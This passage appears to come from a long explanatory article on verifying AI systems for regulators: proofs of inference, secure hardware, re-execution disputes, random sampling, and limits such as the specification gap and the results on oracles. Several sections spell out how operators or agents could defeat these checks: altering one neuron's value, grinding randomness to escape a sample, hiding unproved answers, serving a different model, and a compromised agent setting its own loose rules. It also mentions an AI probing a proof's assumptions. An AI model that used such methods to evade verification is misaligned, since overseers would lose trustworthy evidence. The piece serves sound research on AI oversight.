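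Claims about special chips need the same caution. Some designs reportedly produce proofs more than 1,000 times faster than a CPU, but only three of the 20 designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed were tested on neural networks, all of them image classifiers. Nearly half the designs focus on operations that matter less for language models than sumchecks and lookups do.

### Where the memory goes

Memory is a stricter limit than time, because a prover that runs out of memory produces no proof. At 16 bits per weight, the 270-million-parameter Gemma model is about half a gigabyte. To prove a run of it, DeepProve needed 60 GB of main memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024. On a GPU, DeepProve failed with 40 GB of memory but worked with 80 GB. Xia and colleagues could not prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration they tried.

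Most of this space holds intermediate values, which the prover must keep or recompute because it doesn't know in advance where the verifier will ask for openings. Proving one layer at a time lowers peak memory. A fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes in total but fits on an 80 GB GPU because VeriLoRA clears the memory after each layer. Splitting the text into segments, as zkComposer does, also lowers the peak, though each new boundary needs another commitment.

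### A million replies a day

At zkAgent's rate of 0.30 seconds per token, a 512-token reply from GPT-2 takes 512 × 0.30 ≈ 154 seconds to prove. A million such replies a day need about 154 million seconds of proving. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the company would need about 1,780 servers like zkAgent's running continuously. Proving a filter of GPT-2's size would probably take a similar number of servers, because the filter has to read all 512 tokens of each reply.

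GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Gemma 4 31B has about 250 times as many parameters. If the computation needed for a proof rose in proportion, which is a crude assumption, proving a million replies from the larger model would take about 445,000 servers. At the rate Attestable claims in a single blog post, it would take 112 H100s. Whether a company could afford to prove every answer from such a model may depend on whether that claim is right.

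The regulator would also need storage and computing power. When Xia and colleagues used DeepProve to prove a 512-token reply from the small Gemma model, the proof was 18 MB and took 3.9 seconds to check. A million such proofs a day would take up 18 terabytes of new storage daily and require about 45 machines running around the clock to check them.

Few users would wait 154 seconds for a proof before seeing each reply, so the company would send the answer first and the proof later. The regulator could then find out that a forbidden answer had gone out, but too late to stop it.

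### What the regulator has to trust instead

Most companies today can offer the regulator only a log. noze gives the example of Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models for other firms. Its logs are off by default. When a customer turns them on, they can record a model's inputs and outputs, but not which weights produced the outputs.

Several methods fall between a log and a full proof of every answer. Each takes less computation than a full proof because the regulator accepts an assumption that a full proof wouldn't need.

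| Check | What the regulator has to trust | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The chip's maker, and that nobody has broken into the chip | Protection against an owner who attacks the machine |
| Repeating the computation | At least one of the parties that run the model | Keeping the weights from the other party |
| Opening a few recorded values | That cheating would disturb many of the values | Detection of small changes, and secrecy of the opened values |
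| Proving only the last step | Everything the company did before that step | Any proof about the model |
| Fully proving a sample of answers | That the company can't predict or influence the sample | Detection of rare violations |

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, isn't supposed to be able to read or change what happens inside. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program.

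The program can run at close to its normal speed and use ordinary floating-point numbers, so the company doesn't need circuit equations or an integer copy of its model. The company can also keep the weights secret, because only the protected program needs to read them.

*Attestable Audits* (no connection with the start-up), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that runs a safety benchmark in secure hardware. The prototype hides the benchmark from the model's owner and the weights from the auditor, and users can later check that they are talking to the model that passed. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends an earlier method for small classifiers to large generative models. Large datasets are a difficulty because they don't fit in the protected memory, so the program has to read them from outside.

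Companies already use secure hardware in products. noze cites Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a server its credentials only after the server's signed report matches the expected values. But chip makers limit what they promise. NVIDIA's document on the H100's protected mode excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks". That exclusion matters more to a regulator checking on the company than to a customer worried about hackers, because the company owns the machine and can tamper with it in private.

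A full proof holds even if the prover has complete physical control of the hardware. But both a full proof and a chip's signature certify only that a particular program ran. If the program has a bug like the one in Google's quantum test, the chip will still sign the program's hash, and a zkVM will still prove that it ran.

### Repeating the computation

Another party can run the same model on the same input and compare the results. Running the model twice takes about twice as much computation as running it once, while a proof takes hundreds of times as much. If the results differ, someone has to find out who is right, preferably without running the whole model a third time.

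Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, include a protocol for such disputes. The general method is to have both servers commit to their intermediate results and then to search for the first disagreement. Suppose the run has 1,024 steps:

1. The referee asks both servers for their results after step 512.
2. If the results match, the disagreement began later, and if they differ, it began earlier. Either way, 512 steps remain.
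3. The referee keeps halving the range. After ten rounds, one step remains, for which both servers started from the same numbers and got different answers.
4. The referee calculates that step and rules against the server that got it wrong.

A model with a million times as many steps would need only about 20 more rounds.

The method works if at least one server is honest. If both belong to the company, it can have them return the same false answer, and no dispute will start. If the company's answers are nearly always right, the operator of an outside server may also copy them to avoid doing the computation.

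The other server also needs the model's weights, which in the filter example are the company's secret. The company might let a licensed auditor run that server under contract, but then the regulator has to trust the auditor. Both servers must produce identical numbers, because the search would flag a rounding difference as cheating. As with Schnorr's live protocol, people who didn't take part have to trust the record.

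*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines three methods. Secure hardware gives a provisional answer in less than a second, anyone who disagrees can start a dispute, and occasional, randomly chosen zero-knowledge proofs guard against a broken chip. In simulations, the design handled 99% as many requests as an ordinary central service, at an extra cost of $0.07 per query. Simulations can't show how often real chips fail or real attackers succeed.

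### Opening a few recorded values

Anchuri and colleagues also propose a check that needs only one server. The server records the activation of every neuron during the run and publishes a Merkle root of the record. The verifier then follows one random path backwards through the network:

1. It picks a neuron in the output layer. The server reveals that neuron's value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
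2. The verifier recalculates the neuron. For the example neuron from earlier, it would check that 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 + 5 is 7.
3. It picks one of the neurons that fed into this one and repeats the check, until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons anywhere in the network. This worked badly because discrepancies usually appeared only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass. A path always includes the late layers and connects the output to the true input.

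The server only has to hash its record and reveal a few values, which takes milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues contrast this with zkLLM, which takes around 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. Their proofs are somewhat larger than those of the cryptographic systems. In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and on Llama-2-7B, their check never accepted a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. They also tried several ways of forging a record, and all failed.

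This is good evidence that the check can catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model, but one that wants to change a single score is harder to catch. Suppose the filter's output neuron takes values from 1,000 other neurons, and the company alters one of those values just enough to lower the score from 0.25 to 0.19. The output neuron passes its check because its sum is correct for the altered value. The path then moves to one of the 1,000 neurons at random, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the altered one.

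If the company did this 3,000 times, checking one path per answer would catch it with a probability of about 95%. If the company did it only once, for an important customer, it would almost certainly go undetected. The verifier sees all 1,000 values and might notice an implausible one, but the company could make the change less obvious by spreading it over ten neurons. Checking one path would still have only about a 1 in 100 chance of detecting it.

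Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their formal argument covers only cases where a company substitutes a model that behaves substantially differently, and they rely on experiments for other kinds of cheating. They suggest using the method for repeated audits and for companies that would face a penalty if caught. The check also isn't zero-knowledge, since every path reveals some weights. They discuss ways to add zero knowledge, which would slow the check, but they expect it to remain much faster than current proof systems.

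### Proving only the last step

A company can also make a full cryptographic proof of only a small part of the work. Mnemom, which checks the behaviour of AI agents, has a model judge an agent and then applies fixed rules to turn the model's findings into a verdict. It makes a zero-knowledge proof only that it applied the rules correctly. Mnemom says each proof costs about half a cent, so a million proofs a day would cost about $5,000 a day.

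The proof takes little compute because the rules are simple compared with a language model, but it doesn't cover the judging model. Suppose the rules say that one serious finding makes the verdict "violation", and the model reports one. If somebody deletes the finding before the rules run, the rules correctly return "clear" for an empty list, and the proof is still valid. The simplified filter had the same weakness when its relation checked only that 17 was below 20.

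Such a proof still has some use. If the public values include a hash of the rules and a commitment to the findings, the company can't quietly relax the rules or misapply them. But the regulator has to get its confidence in the findings from somewhere else, for example by requiring the judging model to run in secure hardware. The result then depends on the chip as well as the proof. (Whether the model judged the agent *correctly* is a different question, which no proof of inference answers.)

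### Proving a random sample

Finally, the company could prove whole runs of the model for only some replies. Proving 10% of the GPT-2 replies would take about 178 servers instead of 1,780.

Suppose the regulator independently picks each answer for proof with a probability of 0.1, and the company can't prove a false verdict. A single false verdict then goes undetected with a probability of 0.9, and n false verdicts all go undetected with a probability of 0.9ⁿ.

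| False verdicts | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

Sampling is therefore likely to catch a company that cheats routinely but to miss one that cheats once. A large fine can partly make up for this by deterring cheating, but it can't undo the harm from a dangerous answer that got through. If one false verdict earns the company $1,000 and the sample catches it one time in ten, the fine must be more than $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

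These figures also depend on who draws the sample. A company that draws its own sample can prove only the answers that passed. A fixed pattern, such as every tenth answer, is no better, because the company can cheat on the other nine.

Using a hash to choose which answers the company must prove lets the company manipulate the sample. The company would publish a commitment to all the day's answers, and the hash of that commitment would determine the sample. Wang suggests a similar method for choosing which of NanoZK's layers to check. The company picks the random numbers that go into its commitments, so if the sample includes a false verdict, it can change one random number before publishing anything and get a different sample. With 22 false verdicts, about one sample in ten misses them all, so the company needs about ten tries. With 200, it needs about 1.4 billion, which is still feasible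 on ordinary hardware.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation is safe inside a proof because a false claim has almost no chance of surviving any one challenge. A false claim is much more likely to survive a 10% sample, so the randomness used to choose the sample should come from outside the company. The regulator would send a random number that determines the sample only after the company had published its commitment at the end of the day.

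The company would have to keep every answer, along with the weights and randomness used to produce it, until it knew which ones to prove. The regulator should treat a missing proof as a failed one. Otherwise, the company could claim it had lost the file whenever the sample included a false verdict. The regulator can't pick an answer that the company left out of its commitment, so users need a way to check that their answers are included.

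## What a valid proof leaves unproved

Suppose the company produces a full proof for every answer it reports, and the circuit, keys and verifier have no faults. The regulator then knows that the filter with a certain fingerprint gave each of those answers a score below 0.2. But the regulator wanted to know that no harmful answer reaches users, and valid proofs don't establish this. The filter may pass harmful answers, the private data may be wrong, users may be talking to a different model, or the company may have left the bad answers out of its report.

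### A test that misses the point of the rule

Suppose the company trained its filter mostly on English. A user asks in Welsh how to make a poison, and the filter gives the reply a score of 0.03. The company sends the instructions with a valid proof of that score. Nobody has cheated, but the regulator accepted "a score below 0.2" as a substitute for "harmless", and this reply is harmful despite its low score.

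Gabbay calls this the specification gap and writes that mathematics, logic and cryptography can't close it alone. He leaves it to governance and risk management. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes the same problem in treaties. Inspectors might confirm that a country trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, but somebody would still have to judge whether that limit reduces the danger.

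The regulator can at least estimate the size of the gap. Suppose 1,000 of every million answers are harmful and the filter stops 95% of them. The other 50 go out with valid proofs. If experts read 1,000 random answers that passed, they have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the 50. Running the filter on 1,000 answers that experts already know to be harmful works much better, because about 50 of those would pass. The company can prove the filter's scores on this test without revealing its weights, as long as it commits to the filter before it sees the test. But a test with no Welsh in it would also miss the poison recipe.

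If AI agents could write their own rules, a compromised agent could set a spending limit so high that every order satisfied it, then truthfully prove that it had complied. In Gopalakrishna's system, a governance team therefore signs each rule. The gateway, a small program that checks the proofs, verifies this signature when the team publishes the rule and again each time it looks the rule up. This keeps out unapproved rules, but the team could still approve a bad one.

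### Private data that is false

Gopalakrishna's main example is a trading agent that places a $7.35 million order for a client, under a limit of $10 million. The agent commits to the order's value and proves that it is within the limit without revealing the value.

If the order is really worth $12.5 million, the agent can't prove that 12.5 is less than 10. But it can commit to $7.35 million and produce a valid proof about that number. The proof covers only the committed value, and nothing connects that value to the firm's order records. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limitation than the resources that proofs require.

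His preferred remedy is to run the prover next to the order database, so that the agent never handles the value, and to have the database sign the commitment. If the firm can't change the database that much, the database can give the agent the value and a signature that ties the value to the commitment. The agent then sees the value, but the other agents it deals with don't.

Gopalakrishna also describes a version that uses secure hardware. A protected program reads the value, commits to it and makes the proof. The chip's signed report includes a hash of the commitment, the rule and the order, and the hash that produces the proof's challenges includes the report. This prevents anyone from replacing either the report or the proof with a different one. So far he has tested this only with his mock attestation authority.

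Even a genuine chip would certify only which program made the commitment, not what data the program received. In Amazon's Nitro system, for example, the protected program has no network connection of its own, so everything reaches it through the surrounding machine, whose owner could feed it a false order. Gopalakrishna addresses this with an encrypted connection from the database into the protected memory, so that the owner can delay or block the data but can't alter it. The information identifying the real database must be part of the program that the chip measures, because otherwise the owner could redirect the connection to a fake database.

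With these measures in place, the regulator knows what the database contained, but not whether it was accurate. If a clerk typed the wrong amount, every signature and proof will still verify, and only someone who compares the records with the actual order will notice.

The filter example mostly avoids this gap, because users have the answers they received and can check them against the commitments. The gap would return if the rule depended on a fact about the user, such as being over 18. The proof would be easy, since it only compares a hidden birth date with a public date. But an authority that had checked the birth date, such as a passport office, would need to sign it.

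### A model that users never meet

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a "deployment integrity gap" in their own framework, ZKMLOps. A bank could commit to its approved model and prove to the auditor that this model scored the approved test cases, then use a different model for its customers. Every proof would still be valid. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in the company's cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

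As with the insurer earlier, the most reliable remedy is to give each customer a proof for their own result. It would then hardly matter if the bank had secretly used another model that gave the same result.

Where such proofs require too much computation, Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest other ways to connect the running service to the audited files. Secure hardware can report which model a server has loaded. The bank can keep a signed public log of the models it loads, or a chain of hashes that covers every input and output. Since the bank writes the log and the chain, somebody has to compare them with customers' copies.

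A company can also create this gap by accident, for example by serving the floating-point version of its filter but generating proofs for the integer version.

### The answers without proofs

The company can also omit from its report an answer that broke the rule. If someone else controls the final step, they can refuse anything that arrives without a proof. In Gopalakrishna's tests, a trading server rejected an order with no proof, one with an altered proof, and one with a valid proof for a different order. He warns that this works only if every order must go through the check. An agent that can still reach the market through an old interface can trade without a proof.

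Usually nobody stands between a chatbot and its user in this way. The user's app could refuse to display unproved answers, but the company normally writes the app. The regulator can instead collect commitments from users, as the fairness audit OATH does. That makes sense for loans, because applicants want their cases counted. But a user who asked for a poison recipe and got one has no reason to report it.

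The regulator then has to look for activity that the company hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from checking declared activity. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips,
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips,
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use,
- programmes for whistleblowers,
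- interviews with staff, and
- national intelligence work.

Inspectors can use power sensors, for instance, to estimate how much computation a data centre has done and compare it with what the owner declared. If the declared work accounts for only 90% of the total, they can ask about the rest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology.

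The paper deals with states that use thousands of chips for months. A hidden training run of that size would use a lot of electricity, but a single forbidden answer would use far too little for a meter to detect. To find out about that answer, the regulator would probably have to rely on an employee who saw it.

### Rules that depend on a doctor or a laboratory

Since the filter may miss harmful answers, the regulator might prefer a rule that relies on human judgement, such as "a doctor would consider this medical answer safe". But a doctor's judgement can't be written as a circuit. Chiesa and colleagues treat the doctor as an oracle, a black box that gives answers but whose workings nobody can write down as equations. Laboratory experiments are also oracles in this sense. In October 2026, Chiesa and colleagues proved that some computations that consult an oracle can't have a zero-knowledge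 proof.

In one example, a company has designed a drug and wants to convince a partner that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, without revealing its structure. The simplified version uses a huge table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. Each entry is 0 for a pass or 1 for a fail, decided by an independent coin flip. The company claims that some row contains only zeros and keeps secret which one.

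With three tests and eight molecules, the table might look like this:

| Molecule | Real results | Results the cheat pretends to have |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 111 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

No molecule passes every test, so the claim is false. Suppose somebody has invented a protocol that accepts true claims, rejects false ones and keeps the molecule secret.

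1. A cheat picks a molecule at random, here 101, and runs the honest company's software on it. Whenever the software asks for a result for 101, the cheat supplies a 0. For other molecules it passes on the real results.
2. The partner can consult the real laboratory. Because the claim is false, the protocol must make the partner reject it.
3. Now imagine a world where the right-hand column is real. An honest company there would send exactly the same messages, and the partner would have to accept.
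4. The two worlds differ only in the row for 101. A partner who never asks the laboratory about that row sees the same things in both worlds and must make the same decision in both.
5. The right decisions are different, so the partner must ask about 101. But to ask about a molecule, the partner has to know which molecule it is. In the world with the honest company, the partner has therefore learned the secret.

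With eight molecules, the partner could have tested them all anyway. With 100 tests, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and searching a trillion of them would give about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of finding a row of zeros. So the protocol has revealed something the partner couldn't have found alone.

About 37% of large tables of this kind have no row of zeros. Chiesa and colleagues use this to show that three probabilities must add up to more than 0.36: the probability that the partner rejects a true claim, the probability that it accepts a false one, and the probability that it learns a winning molecule. A useful protocol needs all three to be close to zero.

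Giving the partner more time doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on the partner working quickly. Weakening the privacy requirement so that the partner may learn part of the secret, but not all of it, doesn't help either. The result also applies to debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If only the honest side knows the secret, the opponent and the judge together are in the partner's position, and between them they learn the molecule.

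### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no method works for *every* computation with an oracle, but proofs are still possible in many individual cases. If the doctor only has to judge a public text, the regulator can ask the doctor directly and use a zero-knowledge proof for the private parts. The theorem doesn't affect the company's filter, because the company knows the filter's weights and can write its calculations as circuit equations.

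Real laboratory results also differ from independent coin flips, because similar molecules often behave similarly. A protocol for one particular test might exploit that. The theorem doesn't rule out such a protocol, but somebody would have to find one and show that its questions to the laboratory reveal nothing.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a general solution, which is to have the laboratory sign each result together with the molecule it tested. The partner can check a signature without asking the laboratory anything. If the company simply sent the signed results, they would reveal the molecule, so it keeps them private and proves in zero knowledge that

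- it has a molecule and a set of signed results for it,
- every signature is valid, and
- every result is a pass.

Checking a signature is ordinary arithmetic, so all of this fits into a circuit. To prove a false claim, the company would have to forge the laboratory's signature on a pass. The method works for every computation with an oracle, and the partner can check the proof quickly. It assumes only that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, even with the oracle's help.

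In the medical example, doctors would sign their verdicts, and the company would prove that each answer it sent had a signed verdict of "safe". The regulator would have to trust the doctors to sign only their real opinions and to protect their signing key. The method would keep answers private from the regulator but not from the doctors, who would see every answer they judged.

The theorem assumes that an oracle always gives the same reply to the same question, but people don't always do so. Suppose each doctor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain dangerous answer. A company that secretly asks ten doctors has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval, and it can hide the rejections. The doctors therefore need a shared record, so that each answer gets only one verdict. At a minute per answer, reviewing a million answers a day would take about 2,080 doctors working eight hours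 each.

### From "proof of compliance" to evidence

Some researchers have become more careful about these gaps in their published claims. In the abstract of their paper's first version, Scaramuzza and colleagues offered a process for generating "proof of compliance". In the revised abstract, they say ZKMLOps produces evidence about well-defined computations, which "auditors can use as input to a regulatory compliance determination".

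Before certifying a bank, an auditor must still check where the approved inputs came from, whether the proved statement matches what the regulator requires, and whether the bank uses the model it committed to. Any of these checks could fail even if the proof is valid.

Scaramuzza and colleagues also write that zero-knowledge proofs relocate trust rather than remove it. The auditor no longer has to trust the bank's word about the calculation, but has to trust the cryptography and the link between the proof and the committed files. The revised workflow still returns "compliant" when the proof passes, and a reader who sees only that word could easily take it in the old sense. Returning "score matches committed model" instead would be safer.

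### Turning legal duties into equations

Radoslavov's *ZKAP* proposes translating selected legal duties from two EU laws, the AI Act and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, into polynomial equations. Each time a model ran, the system would make a record that nobody could later change. Regulators would receive proofs, typically smaller than 2 megabytes, and check them in milliseconds without seeing the model or its data.

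Radoslavov, a lawyer, acknowledges that he has no working prototype and that nobody has independently reviewed the design, though he has filed patent applications. He estimates that about 70% of the cryptographic software already exists and that the rest would take about seven months to build. This schedule seems optimistic if the proofs are to cover the model's own calculations, given how slow the published provers are.

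He excludes concepts such as reasonableness, proportionality and legitimate interest, which he leaves to human interpretation. That leaves requirements with numbers in them, some of which would translate well into circuits. A circuit can check that a person is over 18, that a payment is below a limit or that an error rate is under 2%.

Other duties are harder to prove than they look. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime, as Gopalakrishna notes. A circuit could confirm that a given log entry has a time and a hash of the output, but it couldn't show that the system logged everything, because it checks only the entries it is given. Human oversight is even harder to prove. A circuit could check that an employee signed a decision and took at least a minute to do so, but not that the employee thought about it.

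Radoslavov says that people would still exercise judgement when they turn the law into equations. That is a sensible division of work, but a great deal then depends on that translation. He offers guarantees against demographic bias "where such bias can be formally specified", but somebody first has to choose a definition of bias, and that choice may decide whether a lender broke the law.

### One run and every run

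Apart from FairProof's certificates for small networks, the proofs so far concern particular runs of a model. A company might also want to prove that its system obeys a rule on every possible input, which proofs about particular runs don't show.

The neuron from the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 5, outputs 7 for the inputs 3 and 4, which is below the limit of 10. This doesn't show that it obeys the rule for other inputs. For 5 and 0, the output is 15. To cover many inputs at once, we need an argument that applies to all of them. If the first input is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, the output can't exceed 2 × 2 − 0 + 5 = 9, so the neuron obeys the rule for every such pair.

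The company can prove a claim like this without revealing the weights. Suppose the first input lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 4. The neuron's total is linear in the inputs, so its largest value over this rectangle occurs at a corner. The outputs at the four corners are 5, 9, 1 and 5. A circuit that checks those four runs therefore proves the rule for the whole rectangle, including fractional inputs.

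This shortcut doesn't work for large networks, because they have too many linear pieces to check. Testing every input is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. The company would need a general argument about the language model's behaviour on all these prompts and a precise definition of a harmful reply.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

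Some researchers nevertheless want guarantees about everything an AI system could do. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Tegmark and Omohundro write that such a system can't prove a false theorem, however clever it is. People can also check a proof with little computation and without trusting whoever found it. One checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python.

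They therefore propose hardware that will not run a program or carry out an action without a proof that it satisfies agreed rules. If a terrorist tried to use AI to design and release a virus, the chips would not run the design program, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus, and the drones would not spread it. Such hardware could accept zero-knowledge proofs among other kinds of evidence.

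Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove these things about language models, whose inner workings they call "far too messy" for easy formal verification. They would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached. People would still write the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they thought the two really hard steps were writing the code and finding the proof. The SHA-256 circuit that Opus 4.7 wrote and proved correct in Lean suggests that both have since become easier.

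The main objection is that a proof is about symbols while the harms people fear are physical, and better theorem provers don't answer it. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They could rule out certain design errors, but not a broken transistor or a gust of wind. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

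The virus example is harder than the landing example. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to define harm and then predict what the sequence would do in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and some diseases take years to develop.

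The claim that an AI can't do what is provably impossible also depends on the proof's assumptions matching reality. For example, Google's program for testing quantum circuits accepted an operation that physics doesn't allow. A capable AI would have good reason to look for such mismatches.

Supporters can reply that many useful guarantees don't require a model of the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with precise digital goals, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This is a much more convincing use of proof than the virus example, although it wouldn't stop a thief who tricked an employee into giving away a password.

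A cautious rule can also replace a prediction that nobody can make. The synthesiser could require a proof that a sequence is on a list approved by biologists, rather than a proof that it is harmless. A computer can check exactly whether a sequence is on the list, and the customer could keep the sequence secret from the synthesiser's manufacturer. The biologists could still approve something dangerous by mistake, and scientists could not make harmless new sequences until somebody had reviewed them.
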